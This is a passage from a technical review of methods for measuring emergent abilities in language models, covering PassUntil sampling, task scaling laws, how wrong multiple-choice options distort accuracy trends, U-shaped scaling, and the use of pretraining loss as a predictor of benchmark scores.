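A score of zero here means the true rate is probably below 0.3%. A score of 0.1% is a single correct answer, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.003% and 0.56%. For the fourth position, the rise from 70M to 160M is therefore roughly fiftyfold or more, and a small test set cannot explain it.

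The trend below 160M is much less clear. Over all four positions, the 14M model got 0 of 4,000 prompts right, the 31M model 2 and the 70M model 1. These counts are consistent with a constant success rate, but also with a tenfold improvement from 14M to 70M. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with reasonable reliability takes about 23,500 prompts per model. On a task with a one-token answer, reading the probability of the correct token directly from the model takes less compute.

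Away from zero, the usual measure of noise is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). In a version of the copying task with five-token patterns, Pythia scored 45.4% at 160M and 96.3% at 410M, again on 1,000 prompts:

- At 160M, the standard error is √(0.454 × 0.546 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 48%.
- At 410M, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the interval runs from about 95% to 97%.

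The gap of 50.9 points is about 30 times its standard error of 1.7 points, so the choice of prompts cannot have produced it. The 0.4-point drop from 14M (2.1%) to 31M (1.7%) is well within the noise. These standard errors cover only the choice of prompts, not the differences that would appear if someone trained the same model again.

### Larger arithmetic tests for GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as 1 divided by the number of items, so a 100-item test cannot measure an accuracy between 0% and 1%. Exact-match scoring makes this problem worse because it lowers accuracy quickly as answers get longer.

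They therefore predicted that the small GPT-3 models had low but positive accuracy on arithmetic, and generated more problems to check. They used the same four models and the same multiplication and addition tasks as in their rescoring experiment. Every model scored above chance on both tasks. On a logarithmic accuracy axis, the scores rose steadily with model size.

This result is stronger than the smooth edit-distance curves in one respect, because it concerns the same exact-match accuracy that had shown the jump. It shows that the small models sometimes produced correct answers. But the sum of two four-digit numbers can take about 18,000 values, so blind guessing is almost never right, and the crude skills that improve edit distance are also enough to beat it. A small positive score alone therefore doesn't show that a model has begun to learn addition.

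### PassUntil

Anyone can generate more addition problems, but good programming problems take people time to write. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed drawing more answers to the same questions instead. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows for each question:

1. Draw a random answer from the model, according to the probabilities that it assigns.
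2. Check the answer before drawing another.
3. Continue until r answers have passed, or until the number of attempts reaches a cap.
4. If K attempts were necessary, estimate the success rate as r/K. If the cap came first and nothing passed, record zero.

The score for the task is the average over its questions. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and usually capped the attempts at 100,000. If all 100,000 attempts at a question fail, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.003%.

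Multiplying the token probabilities of a reference answer would be quicker, but it misses other correct answers and other ways of splitting the same answer into tokens. For example, GPT-4's tokeniser can split the string "123" in several ways.

The estimate r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. With such small values of r, it is too high on average because a lucky early success raises it so much. When r is 1, the average estimate is about seven times the true rate if that rate is 1 in 1,000, but only 1.4 times if it is 50%. The bias therefore inflates low scores proportionally more than high ones, which makes growth look more gradual than it is. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes the bias.

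Sampling more answers per question doesn't replace testing more questions. With 100,000 answers to each of 20 questions, the estimated success rate on those 20 is very precise, but another 20 might give a quite different average.

### A scaling law for tasks

Hu and colleagues then derived a formula for how the success rate should grow. They assumed that the loss on every token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power law in the parameter count N, with the same exponent α. Adding up the losses and converting them back into a probability gives

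success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

This is the model of Schaeffer and colleagues in another notation, with the answer's length absorbed into c. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α × log N

A task that follows this law can still look emergent. Suppose α is 0.5 and the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger would then succeed 2.6%, 32% and 69% of the time. An ordinary test would show the smallest model at zero, although its actual success rate follows the same law as the larger models' rates.

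To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, each with seven sizes from 0.03B to 2.4B parameters. They trained one series on code and the other on code and general text, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to the six smaller models and predicted the score of the largest on three tasks:

- HumanEval has 164 Python problems, and a program passes if it passes all the unit tests. The cap was 10,000 attempts.
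- Date Understanding asks questions that require working out a date.
- Emoji Movie asks for the name of a film described in emojis. BIG-bench's contributors had cited it as an example of an emergent ability.

One version of the fit uses the average score on a task. The other fits a separate curve to each question, because success rates on easy and hard questions rise at different model sizes. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% at 0.03B parameters to 80% at 1.5B. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and 0.8% at 1.5B. When a hard question had too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues used the model's loss on the reference answer to make up for the missing data.

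| Task and training data | Measured at 2.4B | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question | Relative error of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

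The 0.05% figure in the paper's abstract is the best of the four results and is partly due to luck, since even 10,000 attempts at every HumanEval problem would leave a sampling error of roughly 0.2% of the score. The simpler fit did better on Emoji Movie.

The more serious limitation is that the forecasts are short-range. The largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.5 times as much compute. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that forecasting methods, including this one, usually fit their curves to models that are already past the jump. On Emoji Movie, however, the 2.4B model still fails more than 99% of the time, so it has not reached the jump. The experiment is good evidence that small models improve regularly even while they score zero on ordinary tests, but it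 doesn't establish that this regularity continues through a steep rise.

The assumption that loss can fall to zero may also be wrong. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a similar law to Pythia checkpoints on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using training compute instead of model size. With one attempt per problem, the best fit included a constant of about 2 that more compute would not remove, capping the success rate at about 14%. With 100 or more attempts per problem, the constant was close to zero.

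### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues found several tasks that don't follow the straight line even when the measurements are fine enough, which suggests that poor resolution doesn't explain every jump. They tested eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as turning 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!, using 20 questions per task and up to 100,000 attempts per question.

On five of the eight tasks, the plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N fell more and more steeply, which means the law's exponent α grew with model size. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded, so there were too few points to judge the plot's shape.

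A popular explanation for jumps is that a task has several steps, all of which must go right. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows its own scaling law, the exponent for the whole task shrinks as models grow, because the easy steps improve quickly at first and the hardest step then limits progress. Requiring many correct tokens can make accuracy jump, but under that condition it cannot make the task improve faster than the scaling law predicts.

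Their own explanation is that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. One works passably in small models and improves slowly with size, while another is useless in small models but improves quickly. If the result depends on whichever circuit is better, the curve bends at the model size where the second overtakes the first.

An invented example shows why this matters for forecasting. Model size, N, is measured in multiples of the smallest model, and the two circuits have success rates of exp(−10 × N^(−0.1)) and exp(−40 × N^(−0.8)). The first circuit is better up to about seven times the smallest size. A forecaster who had only models in that range would predict a success rate of 0.18% at 100 times the smallest size, but the second circuit would bring it to 37%. Measuring the small models more precisely would not help much, because the second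 circuit contributes almost nothing to their scores.

The evidence for two circuits is weak. Hu and colleagues showed that a formula assuming two circuits fits the curves better than the simple law, but it has four adjustable parameters instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models. They call their validation superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models. The bend is better supported than the explanation, but each task had only 20 questions, so the measurement would be worth repeating on a larger set.

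### When repeated sampling misleads

PassUntil requires a task on which random guessing almost never works. With four answer options, random guessing succeeds after about four attempts on average, and this 25% success rate hides small improvements. Open-ended tasks can have a milder form of this problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 160M up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition maths problems. A single attempt succeeded 0.27% of the time, but the model solved 57% of the problems at least once. Many answers in such competitions are small whole numbers, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from the much stronger Llama 3 8B, on easier problems.

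The same result shows that an average success rate can mislead. If every problem had a success rate of 0.27%, 10,000 attempts at each would solve almost all of them. The 43% that remained unsolved probably each have a rate below 0.03%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this long tail of problems with success rates close to zero in Pythia models generally. The rate for each question is therefore worth publishing along with the average.

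A checker's errors distort results most when success rates are low. If it wrongly accepts 1 answer in 10,000, a model with no ability will appear to succeed 0.01% of the time. In Emoji Movie, any output that contained the film's title counted as correct, so a model could pass by accident when the title was a common word such as "it". Hu and colleagues removed nine of their 50 questions for this reason.

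Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues tested solutions known to be correct for 122 CodeContests programming problems, and on 35 of the problems the tests rejected some of them. Llama 3 70B solved all but one of 128 school maths problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training, but a score of zero should be checked when the tests can reject correct solutions.

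Compute limits how low a success rate can be measured. A success rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 attempts on average for a single success, so 1,000 such questions would need about 100 million answers from each model. This is why Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used only 128 problems from each of their two benchmarks, which have 8,500 and 12,500. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extrapolates from 10,000 attempts in total to reduce sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare output into a chain of more common events and multiplies their probabilities. For example, four events that each happen one time in ten, given the one before, have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, and each is easy to measure. Some older methods often fail to find the rare output and estimate its probability as exactly zero.

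## Multiple-choice tests, where wrong options matter

Lucky guesses hide small improvements on multiple-choice tests. Instead of sampling more answers, researchers who have a model's weights can measure the probability it gives each option. The score then depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, so a larger model can give the correct answer more probability than a smaller one did and still get the question wrong if a wrong option has a higher probability.

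### From log probability to accuracy

A test program scores one question in four steps:

- log pᵢ = the sum of the log probabilities of option i's tokens, given the question
- pᵢ = exp(log pᵢ)
- shareᵢ = pᵢ / (the sum of p over all the options)
- accuracy = 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise

Renormalising, or dividing each option's probability by the sum for all the options, leaves out anything else the model might have written. It doesn't change which option ranks highest, but the Brier score and several other continuous metrics use the renormalised probabilities.

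Test designers also choose whether to score each answer's full text or only its letter. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe these two common formats. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the program computes the probability of each answer's full text. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the answers, and the program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Small models often handle the lettered format badly, even when they know the answer. In the cloze format, every extra token lowers an answer's log probability, so many tests divide it by the number of characters to keep short answers from winning merely because they are short.

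Here is an invented question in the cloze format, about which gas plants take in for photosynthesis:

| Option | Smaller model: probability | Share | Larger model: probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.020 | 40% | 0.030 | 30% |
| Oxygen | 0.015 | 30% | 0.045 | 45% |
| Nitrogen | 0.010 | 20% | 0.015 | 15% |
| Hydrogen | 0.005 | 10% | 0.010 | 10% |

The correct answer's log probability improves from −3.91 to −3.51. But the probability of "oxygen" triples, perhaps because the larger model has learned that texts about plants and gases often mention it. The answer changes from right to wrong as a result, and the Brier score worsens from 0.50 to 0.73.

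Whether a model answers correctly depends on the gap in log probability between the correct option and the strongest wrong one. Suppose a tenfold increase in model size adds 0.40 to the correct option's log probability and 0.35 to the wrong one's, so the gap grows by 0.05. An error of 0.05 in the estimate of either trend could double the predicted growth of the gap or reduce it to zero. Even good forecasts for each option can therefore fail to predict which one the model will choose.

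### How much predictability each step loses

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures how each of these steps affects the relationship between scores and training compute. It covers twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. For Pythia, it compares finished models from 14M to 12B parameters and, separately, eight checkpoints of the 12B model.

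For every question, they computed the correlation between compute and score across the models of a family. A rank correlation of 1 means that the score rises with every increase in compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the results were:

- With log probability, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75.
- With probability, the figure was the same, because taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the models.
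- With the renormalised share, it dropped to about 40%.
- With the Brier score, it changed little from there.
- With accuracy, it dropped further.

The other benchmarks gave the same ordering of metrics. The ordering held in at least 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

Part of the final drop is unavoidable, because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If only the largest of nine models gets a question right, the rank correlation is just 0.55, even though the pattern isn't erratic. This 0-or-1 scoring doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because the share is continuous. That drop is the strongest evidence that the wrong options are responsible.

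The result also qualifies earlier work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. That score is computed from the options' renormalised probabilities, so it cannot recover the information lost in renormalising. It responds gradually to changes in those probabilities, but they may rise and fall as compute grows, so a continuous metric alone is not enough to extrapolate a trend.

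Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions would not solve the problem. If the correct option has a probability of 0.4, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has the full remaining 0.6. The average probability of wrong options is therefore little help in predicting how many questions the model will get right. The researchers found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option, though they did not try it.

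The measurements concern single questions, so they do not fully support this argument. Average accuracy can rise steadily even when results on many individual questions are erratic, and Wu and Lo found steady improvement on ARC across a large collection of models. The correlations also come from complete model families, including the largest models, so they describe how orderly the existing results are without testing whether the larger models' results could have been predicted from the smaller ones.

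### Raw probability in later tests

Two later studies compared how useful the metrics are to a developer who can afford only small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models with 4M to 1B parameters on 25 collections of text. They then used small models to predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate 1B model on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

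On five of the benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct answer gave better predictions at small sizes than accuracy did. The renormalised share and the margin over the best wrong option behaved like accuracy, even though they are continuous. This supports the view that small models' scores are uninformative more because they depend on comparison with wrong options than because the scoring is all-or-nothing.

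Magnusson and colleagues also found that the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. That total rises even when only the wrong options become more probable, so it can't measure whether a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Raw probability probably depends partly on how familiar the model is with the subject and the style of the answers. Accuracy and the other metrics that compare options tended to predict better than raw probability once compute was within a factor of ten of the 1B target's.

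Qian and colleagues reached a similar result with 26 models of 2B parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. They judged each metric by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above random guessing, and ranked the models consistently. Raw answer probability won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, and accuracy won 6%. For three larger models of 7B to 9B parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%, and accuracy rose more steadily than answer probability. The larger models differ in design and training data, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

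A smooth rise in raw probability is therefore weak evidence that a jump in accuracy is an illusion. The model may steadily improve at producing text of the right kind while its ability to pick the right answer changes abruptly, or doesn't change at all.

### Opposite trends inside a flat average

Wu and Lo looked for changes that a flat average might hide. They tested 56 models from 19 families, including Pythia and LLaMA, on six multiple-choice tasks that show a jump: MMLU, arithmetic, questions in Persian, Hindu knowledge, conceptual combinations and analogies. They scored each answer with a variant of the Brier score:

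score = −(1 − share of the correct option)²

A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores −1. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options scores −0.56. Unlike the full Brier score, this score doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

For each task, they identified by eye the amount of training compute at which accuracy takes off. They averaged every question's score over all the models below that threshold and used the averages to sort the questions into groups by difficulty. The groups behaved differently:

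- On hard questions, scores got worse as compute increased and then improved, in a U shape.
- On easy questions, scores improved, got worse, and then improved again, which Wu and Lo call an inverted U followed by steady improvement.

Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat. The average jumped at about the point where the easy questions started to improve again, because both groups were then improving. This timing didn't fit every task. In the analogies task, the easiest group of questions had not started to improve again by the threshold, while the next two groups had done so well before it.

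An easy MMLU question asks what people make from cacao seeds. The correct answer, chocolate, had a share of 37% in Pythia 70M, 71% in Pythia 160M and 32% in Pythia 1B, where soy sauce had the same share. A hard question asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface. The correct answer, "none of these", had shares of 11%, 2% and 18% in the same three models.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models learn to follow before they learn to ignore it. On one question, which asks where heat "doesn't flow", models below the threshold gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be correct without the negation and 18% to the correct one. For easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They did not test either explanation.

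If the opposite trends are real, flat accuracy before a jump does not show that nothing changed, and sceptics cannot assume that a continuous metric will smooth out the jump. With Wu and Lo's score, the rise on the Persian questions became smooth, but MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply beyond the threshold.

The MMLU threshold of about 3 × 10²² training operations separates the Pythia models from the original LLaMA models. Pythia's largest model took 2 × 10²² operations, so the whole family is below the threshold, where accuracy is flat. The smallest LLaMA model, 7B, took roughly 4 × 10²². Part of the jump in accuracy could therefore come from differences in training data and design between the families.

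### Could the sorting have produced the shapes?

A more basic problem is that Wu and Lo used the same models below the threshold to sort the questions and to draw the curves. This can produce both shapes even if the models are only guessing.

Take three models of increasing size that know nothing about the subject. The smallest and the largest give every option 25%. The middle one puts 70% on an option it favours for no good reason and 10% on each of the others. Sorting by average score puts the questions on which the middle model happened to be right into the easy group and the rest into the hard group:

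| Questions | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy group | −0.56 | −0.09 | −0.56 |
| Hard group | −0.56 | −0.81 | −0.56 |
| All questions | −0.56 | −0.63 | −0.56 |

The easy group follows an inverted U, the hard group follows a U, and the average is nearly flat, although no model has learned anything. Differences in how confident the models are in their guesses are enough to produce this pattern.

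Wu and Lo's published examples fit this pattern. Over the twelve MMLU questions they list, the option that each model liked best had an average share of 44% for Pythia 70M, 57% for Pythia 160M and 33% for Pythia 1B. The middle model was the most confident, so its lucky and unlucky guesses would dominate the sorting. (The twelve questions are illustrations that Wu and Lo selected, so they may not be typical.)

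The numbers for the smallest model are also very coarse. On all twelve questions, Pythia 70M's shares match log probabilities that differ between options by exactly 0, 1 or 2. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two options by 2.7. The cause is probably rounding, since Wu and Lo ran the models with 16-bit numbers. Such rounding would make a small preference indistinguishable from none.

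Sorting may not fully explain the opposite trends. The same procedure produced no such shapes on ARC, HellaSwag or a test of narrative understanding, where accuracy improves steadily with compute. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because even small models do better than guessing on those tests, so chance preferences matter less. The negation example looks like a real distraction, and if models from unrelated families share a wrong preference, it is not random noise. A cleaner test would sort the questions with half of the small models and draw the curves with the other half. The opposite trends would be much more convincing if they survived this test. If they disappeared, the flat part of the MMLU curve would mean that the small models cannot do the task.

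Renormalising also affects these results. When Wu and Lo left it out, the declines and the sharp rise in the overall score disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian questions. On MMLU, the flat stretch and the jump remained. However, the squared score barely changes when very small probabilities change, so log probability would have been a fairer comparison.

### The Slice-and-Sandwich forecast

Wu and Lo used the two trends to predict the jump, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the threshold:

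1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit a curve to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, and extend both to larger amounts of compute.
3. Average the two curves to estimate the score on the whole test.
4. Convert this estimate into accuracy, using the nearly straight-line relationship between the two in the small models.

Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich's forecasts with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, fitted directly to the small models' accuracy. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, which the sigmoid missed. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but didn't predict that the rise would accelerate. On the analogies task, the sigmoid stayed flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that was somewhat too large. Wu and Lo plot these comparisons but don't give error figures, so the improvement over the sigmoid is hard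 to quantify.

The errors in the separate curves were larger than those in the average. On MMLU, the forecast was too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones, so the errors partly offset each other.

The forecasts also depend on choices that are easier to make with hindsight. Wu and Lo fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group and a parabola to the hard group. They explain that they considered only odd degrees for the easy group and even degrees for the hard one because both groups improve beyond the threshold, but that improvement is what the forecasts are meant to predict. A parabola fitted to a U-shaped trend has to rise eventually. The forecasts were poor with a seventh-degree curve for the easy group, or a fourth- or sixth-degree curve for the hard one. A third-degree curve worked for the easy MMLU questions but was too flat for the Persian ones. The fifth-degree forecast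 also failed when it used only MMLU models below about 2 × 10²² operations, instead of 3 × 10²².

The threshold was based on the accuracy of all the models, including those whose performance the method was supposed to predict. Berti and colleagues raise this objection and doubt that the method would work on unseen tasks. Slice-and-Sandwich shows that the small models' scores are compatible with a later jump. To make a real forecast, researchers would have to fix the polynomial degrees and the cutoff before anyone tested the larger models.

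### Grouping questions without the U shapes

The idea of separating questions by difficulty has held up better than the particular shapes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, trained nine models from 122M to 70B parameters on the same mix of data. They drew 100 answers to each question from each of the eight smaller models, grouped questions whose success rates changed in similar ways, and fitted a curve to each group. They then predicted the 70B model's accuracy on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55 percentage points and a largest error of 2.68. The best of the four other methods they tried had an average error of 3.10.

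For most questions, success rates rose steadily with model size, with no early decline. This doesn't directly refute Wu and Lo, because a success rate over sampled answers differs from an option's share, and several of the benchmarks are not multiple-choice. But it means forecasters can benefit from grouping questions without assuming a U-shaped trend.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, build steady improvement into their formula. They borrow a model from educational testing:

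probability of the correct choice = σ(d × (θ − z))

Here σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. As long as d is positive, the curve for a question can only go up. The study covered 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. With difficulties estimated from earlier results, 50 questions per benchmark gave scaling estimates at least as reliable as those from conventional methods. A formula that excludes U shapes can therefore work well for whole benchmarks, although this doesn't prove that it fits every question.

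In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, however, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped or showed no trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in another that used more answer options. The studies also differed in model design and question format, so the number of options may not be the cause. A review of the field in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce these irregularities but don't remove them. Wrong options aren't the only cause of U-shaped curves. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), one arose on a counting task because the chance that a training run would succeed changed with model size.

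There is independent evidence that wrong options affect difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that features of MMLU's answer options explained about 7% of the variation in difficulty, while features of the questions' wording explained about 3%. Questions were harder when the most tempting wrong option closely resembled the right one. Both percentages are small, but they suggest that rewriting the wrong options could move a jump to a different model size without any change in the models.

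### Examining a multiple-choice jump

A researcher who finds such a jump should save the log probability of every option, computed with 32-bit numbers. Three curves plotted against model size can then help explain the jump: the log probability of the correct option, the total probability of all the options, and the correct option's share of that total. If the first two rise steadily and the share turns sharply at the same size as accuracy, the relation between right and wrong options has changed. If the share climbs steadily through the jump, this suggests that the scoring rule produced it.

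Counting the questions that change from right to wrong between two model sizes, and from wrong to right, can reveal changes that average accuracy hides, but these counts need to be compared with what guessing would produce. If two models guess independently among four options, both will score about 25%, and about 19% of the questions will change in each direction, so changes at that rate are not evidence of hidden learning.

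When options are lettered, asking each question several times with the answers in a different order helps separate knowledge from a bias toward one letter. The most direct experiment is to replace the strongest wrong option with an implausible one and retest every model size. If accuracy then jumps at a smaller size, the original threshold was the size at which models could reject that particular wrong answer.

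## Comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size

Rescoring answers or replacing wrong options still leaves model size on the horizontal axis, and size doesn't reflect the text a model trained on. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less training compute, so a plot of these two models would show accuracy falling as size increases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attributes LLaMA-13B's better result to more training tokens and better data filtering.

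Du and colleagues propose using pretraining loss instead, which reflects both the size of the model and the amount of text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a standard formula for this to models with 14M to 600M parameters (N), trained on up to 30 billion tokens (D):

loss = 1.35 + 205 / N^0.283 + 16,597 / D^0.435

The 1.35 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. By this formula, a 100M model trained on 30 billion tokens has learned more than a 600M model trained on 4 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.93 compared with 3.13.

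The same may be true of LLaMA-13B and GPT-3, but their published losses aren't comparable, because Meta and OpenAI measured them on different text and with different tokenizers.

### One curve for all sizes

Two models with the same average pretraining loss could still score differently on exam questions, so it isn't obvious that loss should determine test scores.

To find out, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters, the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. All three had the same architecture, tokeniser and text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on twelve datasets, one English and one Chinese for each of six kinds of task. The table shows the correlations between scores and loss, with the English figure first. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that scores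 rose every time the loss fell, and a linear correlation of −1 would mean that they rose in a straight line as it fell.

| Task | Datasets | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | −0.996, −0.984 | −0.994, −0.982 |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag, ClozeT | −0.996, −0.986 | −0.994, −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE, C3 | −0.977, −0.988 | −0.963, −0.993 |
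| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, CLUEWSC | −0.978, −0.947 | −0.988, −0.972 |
| Exams | MMLU, C-Eval | −0.804, −0.831 | −0.903, −0.884 |
| School maths problems | GSM8K, GSM8K-Chinese | −0.975, −0.948 | −0.874, −0.829 |

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, the points from the three models fell on one curve on every dataset. When they plotted the same scores against training compute, the models followed different curves on most tasks, so loss is a better predictor of scores than compute.

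On the first eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the exams and the maths problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the flat stretch, because RACE also uses multiple-choice exam questions and its scores rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference. RACE supplies a passage to answer from, while MMLU requires knowledge from high school to professional level.

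If the GSM8K maths scores had been pure noise above a loss of 2.2, their rank correlation should have weakened about as much as MMLU's, since the scores came from the same checkpoints. GSM8K's correlation is much closer to −1, so its accuracy was probably improving slowly from very low values before the visible rise.

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They trained each one from scratch because the learning rate falls during a run, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished short run. The scores again fell largely on common curves. But none of the 28 models rose clearly above chance on the exams or the maths problems, so the evidence for a rise beginning at a loss of 2.2 comes from only three training runs. Those three models also showed turning points on three BIG-bench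 tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

### The turning point under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both metrics showed a turning point at about the same pretraining loss as accuracy did. The researchers offer this as evidence against the view that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps.

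The Brier score also improved before models reached the threshold loss, but Du and colleagues explain that this needn't reflect progress on the task. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. A model that always puts 100% on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each letter 25% gets 0.75, though neither uses the question. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore happen just because a model has become less confident in its guesses. The models beat 0.75 only once their loss fell below the threshold.

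Du and colleagues make the same objection to the smooth LaMDA curves that Schaeffer and colleagues published. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those four tasks. The calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from how low the scores were. If they are right, the smaller models' steady improvement does little to show whether they were learning the tasks.

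This reply to the metric argument holds for the exams but doesn't cover the maths problems. Du and colleagues report only exact-match accuracy on GSM8K, and the metric argument is strongest for that kind of score. The exam result is weak for a different reason, discussed in the next section, because the jump on MMLU disappears when every model first gets the same training on the task.

### LLaMA and Pythia

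To see whether the common curve holds for other developers' models, Du and colleagues read losses and scores on six question-answering and commonsense tasks off the figures in the original LLaMA paper. Most points from the 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B models fell on the same curve. The exception was LLaMA-65B in the first 10% of training, when its loss was above 1.8 and it did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its curves, which would distort the earliest points most, but they could not test this without the checkpoints.

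For Pythia, the loss could be measured directly by running the released checkpoints on the Pile. Combining these losses with published scores on six tasks, including WinoGrande and both versions of ARC, again gave one curve per task for all model sizes.

However, neither family can be used to test the threshold. The largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta published neither the intermediate LLaMA checkpoints nor curves for those two benchmarks. Results from both families support the claim that models with equal loss get equal scores, but only on tasks where scores improve steadily.

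### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues redefine emergence to fit these results: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With scores rescaled so that guessing counts as 0, they write

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls.

This definition can account for the older observation that abilities appear at a certain model size. When the number of training tokens is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

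L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability is present when L(N) is below η, which means

(N₀ / N)^α < η − L∞

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The constants from Qin and colleagues can turn this into numbers. N₀ is 205^(1/0.283), or about 148 million, and α is 0.283. With 300 billion tokens, L∞ is 1.35 + 0.17 = 1.52. If the threshold is 2.2, the smallest model with the ability has 148 million × 0.68^(−3.53), or about 570 million, parameters. The threshold moves a long way when the amount of text changes:

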